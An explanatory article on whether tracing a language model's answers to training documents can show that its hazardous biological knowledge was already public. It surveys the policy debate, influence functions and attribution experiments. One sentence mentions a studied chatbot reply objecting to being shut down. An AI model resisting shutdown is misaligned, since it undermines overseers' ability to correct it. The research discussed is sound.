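# Can tracing a model's answers to its training data show that its dangerous knowledge was already public?

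## The claim that dangerous model knowledge is already public

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. Developers first train a model on a pretraining corpus, which can contain tens of billions of passages, and later tune it to follow instructions. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes training text that ranges "from financial models to fanfiction" and mentions scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology. A model trained on such text can answer questions about bread and tax law, and it may also be able to answer some about pathogens and poisons.

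The availability claim, a common reply to worries about misuse, is that a model's dangerous knowledge is already public, so the model adds little or no risk. If a reader can get the same instructions as easily from a library book as from a chatbot, restricting the chatbot achieves little. Whether this is true of any actual model is an empirical question. Since a model's answers come in some way from its training data, one might hope to settle the question by finding the documents behind an answer and checking whether the public can read them.

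In this debate, hazardous knowledge means information that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers mostly measure it through stand-ins. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists several, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Researchers also use this benchmark to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. A high score shows that a model can answer questions close to the dangerous subject, but not where the answers came from or whether an ordinary reader could have looked them up.

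Training data attribution is any method that links a model's output to particular training documents. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, start by asking how the model would behave if one or more documents were removed from the corpus or added to it. Suppose a model tells a baker that a loaf collapsed because the dough proved too long. The direct test is to remove a candidate document, such as a baking forum post, retrain the model, and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. That change is the document's influence. Influence is different from support, which means that the document states or implies the answer. One method of this kind involved training over 100,000 networks on different subsets of the data, which nobody can do with a large language model, so researchers estimate influence instead. Some look for training documents that resemble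 the answer. This takes little compute, but a document can resemble an answer without having affected it. Others use gradients, which describe how each document would adjust the model during training, to work out which documents pushed the model towards the answer.

### The claim in use

In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argued that the added risk from language models was still unclear, because many "may not do much more than regurgitate" what the internet and libraries already hold. They were responding to a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The organisers concluded that such models would soon make the means to cause one widely accessible. The press covered the exercise, and it contributed to proposals to license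 or restrict language models.

In their appendix, they try to show this by hand, with a table that pairs chatbot answers reported by the MIT group with Wikipedia passages on the same topics. In the first row, a short list of names, the two columns match. In later rows, the Wikipedia passages discuss the same general worry but mostly do not include the chatbot's specific claim. The table is also not a trace, because it shows that Wikipedia covers the same topics but not which documents the chatbots' answers depended on. And whoever compiled it searched Wikipedia with the chatbots' answers already in hand, which is a help that a beginner would not have.

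*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the article but drops its hedge. This position paper, about models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, states flatly that accurate information about dangerous pathogens "is publicly available on the Internet" without any such model. Bommasani, Liang and Ho co-wrote both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

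Others have made the claim more broadly. *AI Biorisk*, an essay critical of proposed controls on AI, doubts that chatbots alone would meaningfully aid an attack "beyond what already exists on the Internet". In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, reasoning that they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. Lawmakers have since used the idea in frontier-AI laws in California and New York, which leave some publicly accessible information out of the harms they cover.

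### The 2023 forum dispute

The two sides debated this at length on web forums in late 2023. In the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that warned against openly releasing highly capable models. 1a3orn found that a surprising number led back to the MIT classroom exercise, in which no group of students had tried the same task with a search engine.

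The essay proposes two tests for any such warning. The Principle of Substitution calls for evidence that models can provide information that people "cannot also easily access through other means". The Blocker Principle calls for evidence that lack of this information is what stops attackers. By 1a3orn's account, a textbook must add "only a little inconvenience" to count as a substitute for a model, so even the critic's version of the claim depends on effort as well as on whether the information exists somewhere.

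A second study, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), came out while 1a3orn was writing. The researchers organised a hackathon in which people with some training in biology put openly malicious questions to two copies of Meta's Llama 2, one of them with its safeguards removed. The copy without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Again, there was no group with only a search engine. The researchers had anticipated the objection and did not claim that models provide information that is "otherwise unattainable". They argued that models simplify material for non-experts and save them from searching through many pages, and that ease affects what people try to do.

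1a3orn answered by imagining a world that got web search only in 2020 and rewriting the passage with "Google search" in place of the models. The new version reads just as well, yet almost nobody would conclude from it that search should be illegal. This is a good reply to the policy conclusion but a weaker one to the factual conclusion, since search engines may have made dangerous information easier to use, and societies may have accepted that for the sake of search's other benefits.

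One of the study's authors agreed in the comments that a search-engine control would have made the work more rigorous, and that without it the study could not establish that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. But the author thought it was a mistake to infer that models do little because textbooks are public. People use models as "cheap domain experts", the author wrote, and more capable models would be better at this. On another forum a critic asked what the models added to Google, and an author replied: "Yes, the information is available on Google." The team was concerned with whether a future model could guide an unskilled person through a process that the person did not understand. The critic doubted it, arguing that people who have instructions may still be unable to follow them. Even scrambled eggs, which the critic had tried to teach the family's children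 to make, take a lot of experience. By this stage neither side disputed that the facts were public, but they still disagreed about what someone without skill could do with them.

Part of the dispute was in effect about attribution. The team had further trained its unsafeguarded copy of the model on published virology papers, and critics objected that any dangerous answers were then due to the papers and not the model. According to a revised version of the study, this training had made essentially no difference. 1a3orn pointed out that the team had run no experiment comparing a copy trained on the papers with one that was merely unsafeguarded. Such an experiment would have measured the papers' influence on a small scale, but neither the team nor its critics had measured it.

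### Where the two sides stood in 2025 and 2026

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2025) makes the sceptical case. From the studies available at the time, it concludes that getting information from then-current public models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of a biological attack compared with having the internet. Several of its authors work for the model developers Cohere and Mistral, and others work for universities and research institutes. The conclusion rests on a few trials with models of the GPT-4 generation, which are much less capable than later models, and the review leaves open the effect of more capable systems. It also makes a version of the blocker argument, that information is an early step in a long process that also requires materials, laboratories and trained people.

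The same reasoning can also support controls, because if publication makes later controls pointless, that is a reason to act before publication. After more than 100 researchers endorsed limits on certain biological datasets, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (February 2026) explained the urgency by noting that regulation "won't matter" once the knowledge is widely distributed.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the claim outright. He recalls that sceptics in 2023 said everything necessary was on Google, and he replies that this "was never true". Genomes are free to download, he says, but certain key steps and much practical know-how cannot be found that way. He also says that by the end of 2023 models were giving information on some steps that Google did not provide. The essay does not identify the answers or their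 sources, so an outsider cannot check this last claim. Anthropic's September 2025 post argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. This argument would hold even if every fact were online.

Anthropic sells models and campaigns for rules on them, so outside views are useful here. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes long dialogues with three models from 2024 and concludes that they could already guide a motivated user. Such dialogues show what a model provides, but not what the same user would have managed without it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing one question and "trying and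 probably failing" to search for the pieces.

*No More, No Less* (2026), a technical paper on limiting what each user can get from a model, asserts that access to such information was "highly safeguarded" before language models. Read literally, this contradicts the claim that the information was already public. But the barrier the paper describes is the years of education that weapons work typically required, which could exist even if every relevant paper were publicly available.

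### Marginal risk

What the two sides are arguing about, under various names, is marginal risk: the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it. The idea in its present form goes back to February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around it, adapting the methods that computer-security specialists use to analyse threats. Anyone who warns that open models enable some misuse should, on their account, do six things:

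1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add to this starting point.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The claim that dangerous knowledge is already public matters at the fourth step of the framework. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" gives the example of a model that merely duplicates an existing risk by providing biological information also found on Wikipedia. The paper applies the framework to seven published studies of different misuses and finds the analysis incomplete in six, including the hackathon study. It notes that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but is not enough to demonstrate an added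 risk. Such an analysis doesn't show that the added risk is small either, so the paper is not proof that open models are harmless, though some people cite it as such.

One of Kapoor and colleagues' examples shows that public availability may reveal little about a model's marginal risk. Photo-editing software had let people fake intimate images of others for many years, but Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk from open image models to be considerable, because people can adapt these models to depict a specific person and non-experts find them much easier to use. They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that look for software flaws, partly because attackers already had similar tools and defenders can use the new ones too.

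The framework has some acknowledged limits. It does not weigh added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, and it covers only kinds of harm that someone has already thought of. The answer also depends on the chosen baseline, which may be web search, a closed model or something else. If the baseline already includes a strong free model, the next one will seem to add very little risk.

### The argument laid out

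Written out in full, the availability claim is an argument with three premises:

1. The model's answer restates what identifiable training documents say.
2. Those documents are open to the public.
3. A person without the model could find, understand and combine them with similar effort and reliability.

These premises are supposed to imply that the model adds no material risk. In debate, people usually state only the middle one and leave the others implicit.

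Perhaps the corpus includes a public forum post saying that dough left too long will collapse. The baker still has to find that post, choose it over the dozen others that attribute the problem to the flour or the oven, and recognise the fault in their own loaf. An experienced baker can do this in a minute, but someone who has never baked might give up. The chatbot's answer is very useful to that person, even though every word of it was already public.

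If one of its premises is false, this argument for low risk fails, but that does not show that the model is dangerous. An attacker may lack materials or patience, and the Blocker Principle would apply even if the model provided entirely new information. Sceptics often treat this argument and the one from the Blocker Principle as the same, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

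Attribution bears directly on whether an answer restates training documents. If a trace finds a post that states the baker's answer, and the answer depends on that post, the premise is about as well supported as it could be. If nothing in the corpus comes close, or if thousands of documents each contribute a little, the premise is doubtful. Attribution could also test Amodei's opposing statement that models went beyond Google, because that is a claim about where answers come from. A trace might show a plain public source for some of them.

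Attribution can help establish whether the documents are public by identifying which ones to check. Someone still has to check them because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a corpus may also contain licensed books and logs of private conversations. A sceptic could fairly object that tracing is unnecessary here, because if any public page states the answer, the information is public whether or not the model learned it from that page. Guha and colleagues took this approach with Wikipedia, and it may be enough for a single fact. It works less well for a long answer whose parts are on different pages.

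Attribution reveals hardly anything about the premise that a person could do as well without the model, because that depends on the person's skill and time. If the sources turn out to be many and obscure, a trace might suggest that the job is hard, but it cannot measure what a beginner would achieve with them. A short list of sources can even make the job look easier than it is, because a person without the model would not have the list.

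### What attribution's own researchers expected of it

Cheng and colleagues' report surveys what attribution could do if it worked well. They wrote it in mid-2024 for the Future of Life Foundation and posted it as a preprint in January 2025. They expected that a first pass over a leading model's corpus would cost about as much as the original training, and that reliable use on such models was two to five years away. Their list of uses includes correcting false statements, choosing better training data, detecting copyrighted text, paying royalties to writers and helping outside auditors, but not testing the claim that dangerous model knowledge is already public.

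Two ideas in the paper come close to this claim. The paper suggests that auditors could question a model and see which training passages lie behind its answers, to check compliance with copyright and discrimination law. It also asks whether a model that gets a mathematics problem right has worked it out or has simply seen enough similar problems with their solutions. The same question, whether an answer restates its sources, arises for dangerous knowledge.

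They doubted that attribution would do much to reduce extreme risks, including biological and nuclear catastrophes. They wrote that the benefits to society at large would not "move the needle significantly", and they did not find attribution to be "a critical factor for any specific source of risk". They thought it might even raise the danger for a while by helping developers build more capable models. They were most hopeful about research on how training data gives rise to traits such as deceptiveness. These conclusions rest on informed judgement rather than measurement, but the organisation behind them has a stated mission of reducing such risks and had little reason to play down a tool that might help.

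No published study appears to have traced a model's hazardous answers to their sources in order to test the claim that the knowledge was already public. A search of the preprint archive arXiv on 6 December 2026, covering papers since January 2025, found none. The nearest result was *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filters dangerous documents out of the corpus before training and then examines what the model can still answer. One search of one archive can miss studies, and developers, who hold both the models and the corpora, may have run such traces without publishing them.

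## Three things meant by tracing an answer to its source

To trace a model's answer to its source, a person must first decide what makes a document the source. Researchers have used at least three tests, looking for documents that contain the answer's exact words, documents that state or imply what the answer says, or documents without which the model would have answered differently. These tests often pick out different documents, so someone who uses the wrong one can prove something true that has no bearing on whether the knowledge was already public.

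*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions that distinguish the three. Each definition relates a document to part of the model's answer, read in the context of the question.

The simplest meaning is verbatim overlap. In the strict version, a document counts only if it contains a given stretch of the answer word for word. Many researchers relax this and count any document that shares a run of words of some chosen length with the answer.

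A text can support an answer by closely paraphrasing it or by containing information from which a reader could infer it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, a page that gives it as 3,475,000 metres supports the answer while sharing almost none of its wording. A human reader or a purpose-built program has to judge whether the answer follows from the text, and both make mistakes. Support also doesn't require truth, so a page with the wrong diameter supports an answer with the same wrong diameter.

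Influence is the effect of leaving a document out of training, and Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure it. A researcher can measure how much less probable the original answer becomes, or check whether the retrained model's answer still means the same thing. Suppose a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. If it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain web page, the page contributed to the content of the answer. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the page affected only the phrasing. Existing methods measure the change in probability, so a document can get a high influence score even if it affected only the wording.

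Anyone who has both the answer and the document can check overlap and support. Influence also depends on the model, so the same document can strongly influence one model's answer and have no influence on another's.

### The influence formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive step by step the usual formula for estimating influence from a single trained model. For a document d and an answer a, it is:

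influence of d on a = −∇L(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It is low for a text when the model gives that text a high probability. ∇L(a) is the gradient of the answer's loss, a list with one number for each of the model's weights, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. ∇L(d) is the same kind of list for the document. H⁻¹ adjusts the document's list, and the raised T means that the two lists are then multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

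H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, even a small move would spoil the model's fit to its other training documents. The weights can move much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat without much effect on that fit. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the document's effect in steep directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

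The formula comes from imagining that the developer gives document d a little extra weight, ε, during training. The gradient of the total loss, including this extra weight, is zero at the best possible parameters. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε shows that the best parameters shift by −H⁻¹∇L(d) for each unit of ε. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(a) gives the change in the answer's loss. In a corpus of N documents, an ε of 1/N corresponds to adding another copy of d, and −1/N corresponds to removing it. Because the formula is a linear approximation, it gives adding and removing d equal and opposite effects.

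Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training documents. If the gradient of the answer's loss is −3, the gradient of one document's loss is −2 and the curvature is 4, the document's influence is −(−3) × ¼ × (−2), or −1.5. Adding another copy of the document would change the answer's loss by −1.5/1,000, or −0.0015, making the answer about 0.15% more probable. Removing the document would make the answer less probable by about the same proportion. A negative influence therefore means that the document made the answer more probable. Some papers drop the minus sign so that such documents get positive scores, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one uses.

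The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so no one computes it directly. Competing methods differ largely in how they approximate it.

Another problem, which more computing power would not solve, is that the derivation assumes training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Large networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the formula as describing how the finished model would change if someone put a little more weight on the document while penalising any large departure from the model's present weights and outputs. This change may differ from the effect of training a new model without the document, and only such retraining can show by how much.

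### A question about a bridge

Suppose someone asks a model when the Alder Bridge (an invented example) opened, and it replies, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931." Its training data contains three relevant documents. The first, a news report, states the date in exactly those words. The second, a local history, paraphrases it as "Alder's river crossing took its first traffic in 1931." The third lists a dozen similar bridges elsewhere, with entries such as "the Birch Bridge opened in 1931", but never mentions Alder.

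| Document | Rank by verbatim overlap | Rank by support | Rank by influence (one possible result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report stating the date | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| Local history paraphrasing it | 3 | 1 (tied) | 3 |
| List of similar bridges | 2 | No support | 1 |

The news report shares all six words of the answer, the list shares a run of four ("Bridge opened in 1931"), and the local history shares only the last two. Overlap therefore ranks the list, which doesn't mention the Alder Bridge, above the local history, which gives the bridge's opening date. Support reverses the order of those two, because the local history, like the news report, establishes the date and the list does not.

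The influence ranking is only an illustration, since it would depend on the model. The list could well come first because every entry reinforces the pattern of a bridge's name followed by "opened in" and a year around 1930, which makes any answer of that form more probable. The news report and the local history both give the date, so if the developer removed one, the model could still learn it from the other. Each therefore has little influence alone, even if removing both would change the answer. If only the news report gave the date, it might come first.

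A page saying "It is a myth that the Alder Bridge opened in 1931" would have as much verbatim overlap with the answer as the news report does, but it would not support the answer.

### Tracing facts through a whole corpus

The same split appears in a large experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave the model 5,415 simple facts as sentences to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", and looked for the documents behind them. Their method, TrackStar, is a version of the influence formula that compresses gradients and scales them to the same length, so that documents with unusually large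 gradients do not dominate. The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

They compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Gecko represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and finds texts with similar lists. On a smaller collection, they also tested an older gradient method called TRAK.

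To measure support, they checked how high each method ranked the first document that stated the fact. A method scores 1 for a fact if that document comes first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. The average over all facts is the mean reciprocal rank. They also counted how often at least one such document appeared in the top ten. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this over the top ten documents for each fact.

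| Documents searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Rise in probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| | TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| 365 million C4 passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
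| | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but much worse at finding documents that move the model towards it. Training the model on Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, less than training it on the sentences TrackStar chose. A text that states the same fact as the model's answer can therefore affect the model less than one that doesn't.

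Both halves of this result should be discounted somewhat. The influence test suits gradient methods because a training step moves the weights along the document's own gradient, which TrackStar uses. The support test suits keyword search because the query names the person or place, and a document stating the fact will usually contain that name too. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for attribution methods, criticises earlier fact-tracing tests for this overlap in wording and paraphrases documents so that it no longer gives the source away. Across its tests, which also cover choosing training data and detecting toxic examples, no method was best at everything, and in some applications simple alternatives matched or beat attribution.

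TRAK's near-zero scores show that a tracing method can seem to work on a few hundred documents and still be useless on millions. When Chang and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which each fact had only 300 decoy sentences, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, close to the published figure. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it fell to 0.001. They think this is largely because TRAK differentiates a different quantity from the ordinary loss and does not scale gradients to equal length.

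The C4 passages had no ready-made labels, so a program judged whether each one stated the fact. In a blind check of 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages, the researchers found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. About half of the errors were borderline cases in which a passage suggested the fact without strictly establishing it. These error rates are too small to explain why keyword search beat TrackStar, and both search methods also beat it on the Wikipedia sentences, whose labels did not come from this program. But in a dispute over a single answer, one wrong judgement could decide whether the answer counts as public.

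The gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew. Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion weights, and TrackStar ranked supporting documents higher in larger models and later in training. They infer that more capable models rely more on documents that state the fact. The trend may continue in today's far larger models, but it was measured on one-line facts. For other kinds of output, the most influential passages can have less in common with the answer's wording and literal content as models grow. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which a chatbot objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared stray phrases with the reply. For one with 52 billion, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer talks with a crew member who is about to leave it.

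### What influential documents contain

Chang and colleagues examined why so many influential documents fail to state the fact. For moderately common facts, which appear 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the documents in TrackStar's top ten supported the answer, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the two names in the fact. For the completion that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top document explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Like the list of bridges, it has the right form but is about something else. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top document was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

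Other documents only partly supported the answer. The top result for a Dutch writer's native language was a genealogical entry saying he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader might guess the language. Some results were unrelated. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top document was a notice for a podcast about comics. Well-known facts were also harder to trace, because a model may learn them early, and the documents that state them then have only small gradients in the finished model.

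A newer experiment, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), used much smaller models but controlled their training data more tightly. The researchers removed sentences and retrained models to select facts that a model had learned from identifiable sentences, then checked whether influence methods would find those sentences. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence contained only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. Only 19% contained both, so most of the top sentences did not state the fact. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned a correct name. The researchers attribute the fragments' high scores to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. They still consider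 most of the top sentences relevant, since a model may learn which answers are likely in general from sentences that mention only one name.

A researcher also can't save money by substituting one kind of method for another. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models they had further trained for particular tasks. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning and shared words ranked the same documents quite differently. The rankings from gradients and from similarity of meaning were almost uncorrelated. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report whichever gives the desired result. Both sides in a dispute over regulation would have a motive to do this.

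### Word-for-word matching at full scale

Verbatim overlap is less informative than support or influence, but it is by far the easiest to check. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and their training data, runs a public tool that searches all of that data for verbatim matches to an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

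OLMoTrace is fast because its developers sorted the corpus in advance. They built an index that orders every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words, so a program can look up a phrase without reading the documents one by one. For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the runs with the least common words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by how closely they match the whole exchange.

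Many of the documents the tool finds are only loosely related to the answer. In an early version, a human expert graded the top results for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. After the developers adjusted the settings, the language model GPT-4o graded the results, and the corresponding averages were 1.82 and 1.50. The tool can still help users check facts. In one of the developers' examples, a model's answer includes the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool links to a web page with the same words. The user can read the page and decide whether it supports the claim.

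That last step is up to the user. Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that nobody should treat the retrieved documents as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. In the bridge example, the tool could find the news report and the page calling the date a myth, but it would have no basis for connecting the local history's account with the answer. A match also doesn't reliably show that a document influenced the answer. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models retrained without certain memorised passages could still complete about 40% of them word for word, often because near-copies remained in the corpus.

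A long match on a public page is a good lead for the availability claim, but a lack of matches is little evidence against it. Models routinely rephrase what they learned, so all the information in an answer can be public even if the answer shares no distinctive phrase with any page.

### Telling support from resemblance

A search for support has to reject documents that cover the right topic but omit the crucial fact. To test this, Microsoft researchers Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, so that no model could have learned about them elsewhere. They further trained nine openly available models on the articles and asked them short questions. For each article they also wrote decoys that kept the name, the style and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed for the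 answers. A decoy for the Alder Bridge would be a full article about the bridge with no opening date.

An attribution method received a model's answer, and in some versions the question, and ranked the documents. Recall@10 is the percentage of cases in which the true source or a faithful paraphrase of it ranked in the top ten. The researchers asked each question plainly and in several altered forms that made the source harder to recognise. Averaged over all models and all forms of the question, the best of eleven existing search methods scored 37.3%, and a program the researchers had trained to tell true sources from decoys scored 52.2%. On plain questions, the best existing method scored 55.7% and the trained program 77.2%.

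The improvement is large, but the better program still missed the source in almost half of cases, under conditions much easier than a real investigation. The models had been trained on the articles three times just before the test, and there were only thousands of candidate documents. Given TRAK's collapse, assuming that the same scores would hold for billions would be rash. The program also learned from examples with known sources, which an investigator of a real corpus would have to obtain. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, relative to the others searched, and caution against reading it as proof that the document caused the answer.

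### The notion that the availability claim needs

The availability claim is about the content of public documents, so the relevant relation is support. To show that the Alder Bridge's opening date was already public, a developer has to produce a public page that gives the date.

Worledge and colleagues describe two features of support, and both back up the objection that a developer can prove the claim without tracing anything. A supporting document can come from inside or outside the training data. The set of supporting documents also doesn't depend on the model, so the same pages would support the same answer from a different model. A library book that the developer never used for training would therefore serve as well as a page in the corpus.

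High influence would not be enough to prove the claim either. Even if the ten most influential documents behind an answer were all on the open web, the answer might appear in none of them, as with the list of bridges. Its absence from those ten would not disprove the claim, since another public page might state it plainly. The figures from Chang and colleagues suggest how often influence rankings miss passages that state the answer. In C4, keyword search put a supporting passage in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. So, if the program's judgements are right, for at least 33% of the facts the corpus contained a passage stating the fact, but the influence ranking left every such passage out of its top ten.

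A model can produce an answer that depends entirely on public documents but appears in none of them, by combining them or drawing an inference. A trace of influence to those documents therefore does not show that anyone had published the answer. Some people defend the availability claim by arguing that a model trained on public text can only repeat what is public, and such a trace can look like evidence for their argument even when the answer was never published.

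Influence is the right notion for other purposes, such as working out which documents a developer would have to remove to change what a model says. The corpus is a reasonable place to look for support, since it is large and the developer already has it. But the developer needs to search it well and read the results carefully, and in the experiments so far keyword search has been better at finding support than the influence formula. If the search finds no page that states the answer, the answer may still have been public, because the search may have missed a paraphrase or the developer may never have collected the page.

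## How far a trace can be trusted, and who can make one

A search for the documents behind an answer can produce a false trace, which is a document that doesn't support the answer, such as an article about the Alder Bridge that never gives its opening date. It can also produce a missed trace, where it fails to find a supporting document that exists. False traces make an answer look public when it may not be, which helps a developer who wants to show that the model added nothing, while missed traces help a critic by making the answer look new.

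By reading a document, a careful reader can catch a false claim that it supports an answer. Reading is much less help in checking whether the document influenced the answer. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this problem with image generators. When the researchers traced a generated skateboarding picture, every method ranked skateboarding scenes first, including methods that compare only how pictures look and don't use the generator at all. They conclude that plausible top results are not in themselves evidence that a ranking is right.

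### An answer in six parts

A sound source shows only that the parts of an answer it states were public. Suppose a model's sourdough recipe specifies the flour, water, kneading, proving time, oven temperature and steam. A public recipe with the same oven temperature shows that the temperature was public, but it is no evidence that the proving time was.

A developer who wants to show that all six parts were public needs a genuine source for each, and small error rates compound. The program Chang and colleagues used to judge support had a false positive rate of 13%. If we assume from this that each accepted document has a 0.87 probability of being genuine, the probability that all six are genuine is 0.87⁶, or about 0.43. More often than not, at least one part of the answer would rest on a document that doesn't support it.

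This calculation assumes that the six judgements are independent, so a mistake about one part doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. But a program might misread six passages from the same baking site in the same way. If the mistakes always occurred together, the probability that all six judgements are right would stay at 0.87. If no two ever occurred together, it would fall to 0.22. With independent judgements, each would have to be right 99.1% of the time to give 95% confidence in the whole answer. A person who knows the subject can reduce the risk by reading all six documents, which takes much less work than finding them.

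### When a search finds nothing

An empty search is weaker evidence that an answer has no source in the corpus if the search often misses sources, or if the answer was likely to have one to begin with. Suppose a search finds a source four times out of five when the corpus contains one, and never reports a false one. If half of all answers of this kind have a source in the corpus, there is still a one-in-six chance that an answer has one after an empty search. If nine in ten have a source, the chance is almost two in three.

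Influence methods miss a larger share of a fact's sources when many documents state it, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so they knew every source. In one task, each fact was the value that a made-up function always returns, and between 1 and 50 differently worded documents taught it. For a fact with 50 sources, they counted how many of those sources ranked in the top 50. As the number of sources rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC, the version of the influence formula that Grosse and colleagues used, found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When the researchers added decoys that copied the wording of the test question but described a different function, TRAK found almost none of the true sources.

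The availability claim needs only one public page for each part of an answer, so some of these figures are less of a problem than they look. At a score of 0.45, about 22 of the 50 sources would be in the top 50, and a reader would find one quickly. TRAK's result with decoys is more worrying, because a reader might find only look-alikes.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how influence methods score a document. A fact usually depends on a few words, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. The ordinary loss makes this worse because it multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model gives "1931" a probability of 99%, the factor is only 0.01.

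Using a loss without this factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Keyword search did well without these changes, partly because the invented functions had distinctive names. Every answer was a single token, and the model had learned the facts in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of documents), so it is unclear how much the changes would help with a long answer learned in pretraining.

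### Checking influence by retraining

To check influence scores, researchers remove many different sets of documents from the training data, train a new model without each set, and record how much the loss on an answer changes. They also predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed documents. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the rankings of the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and about 0 when the predictions are random guesses.

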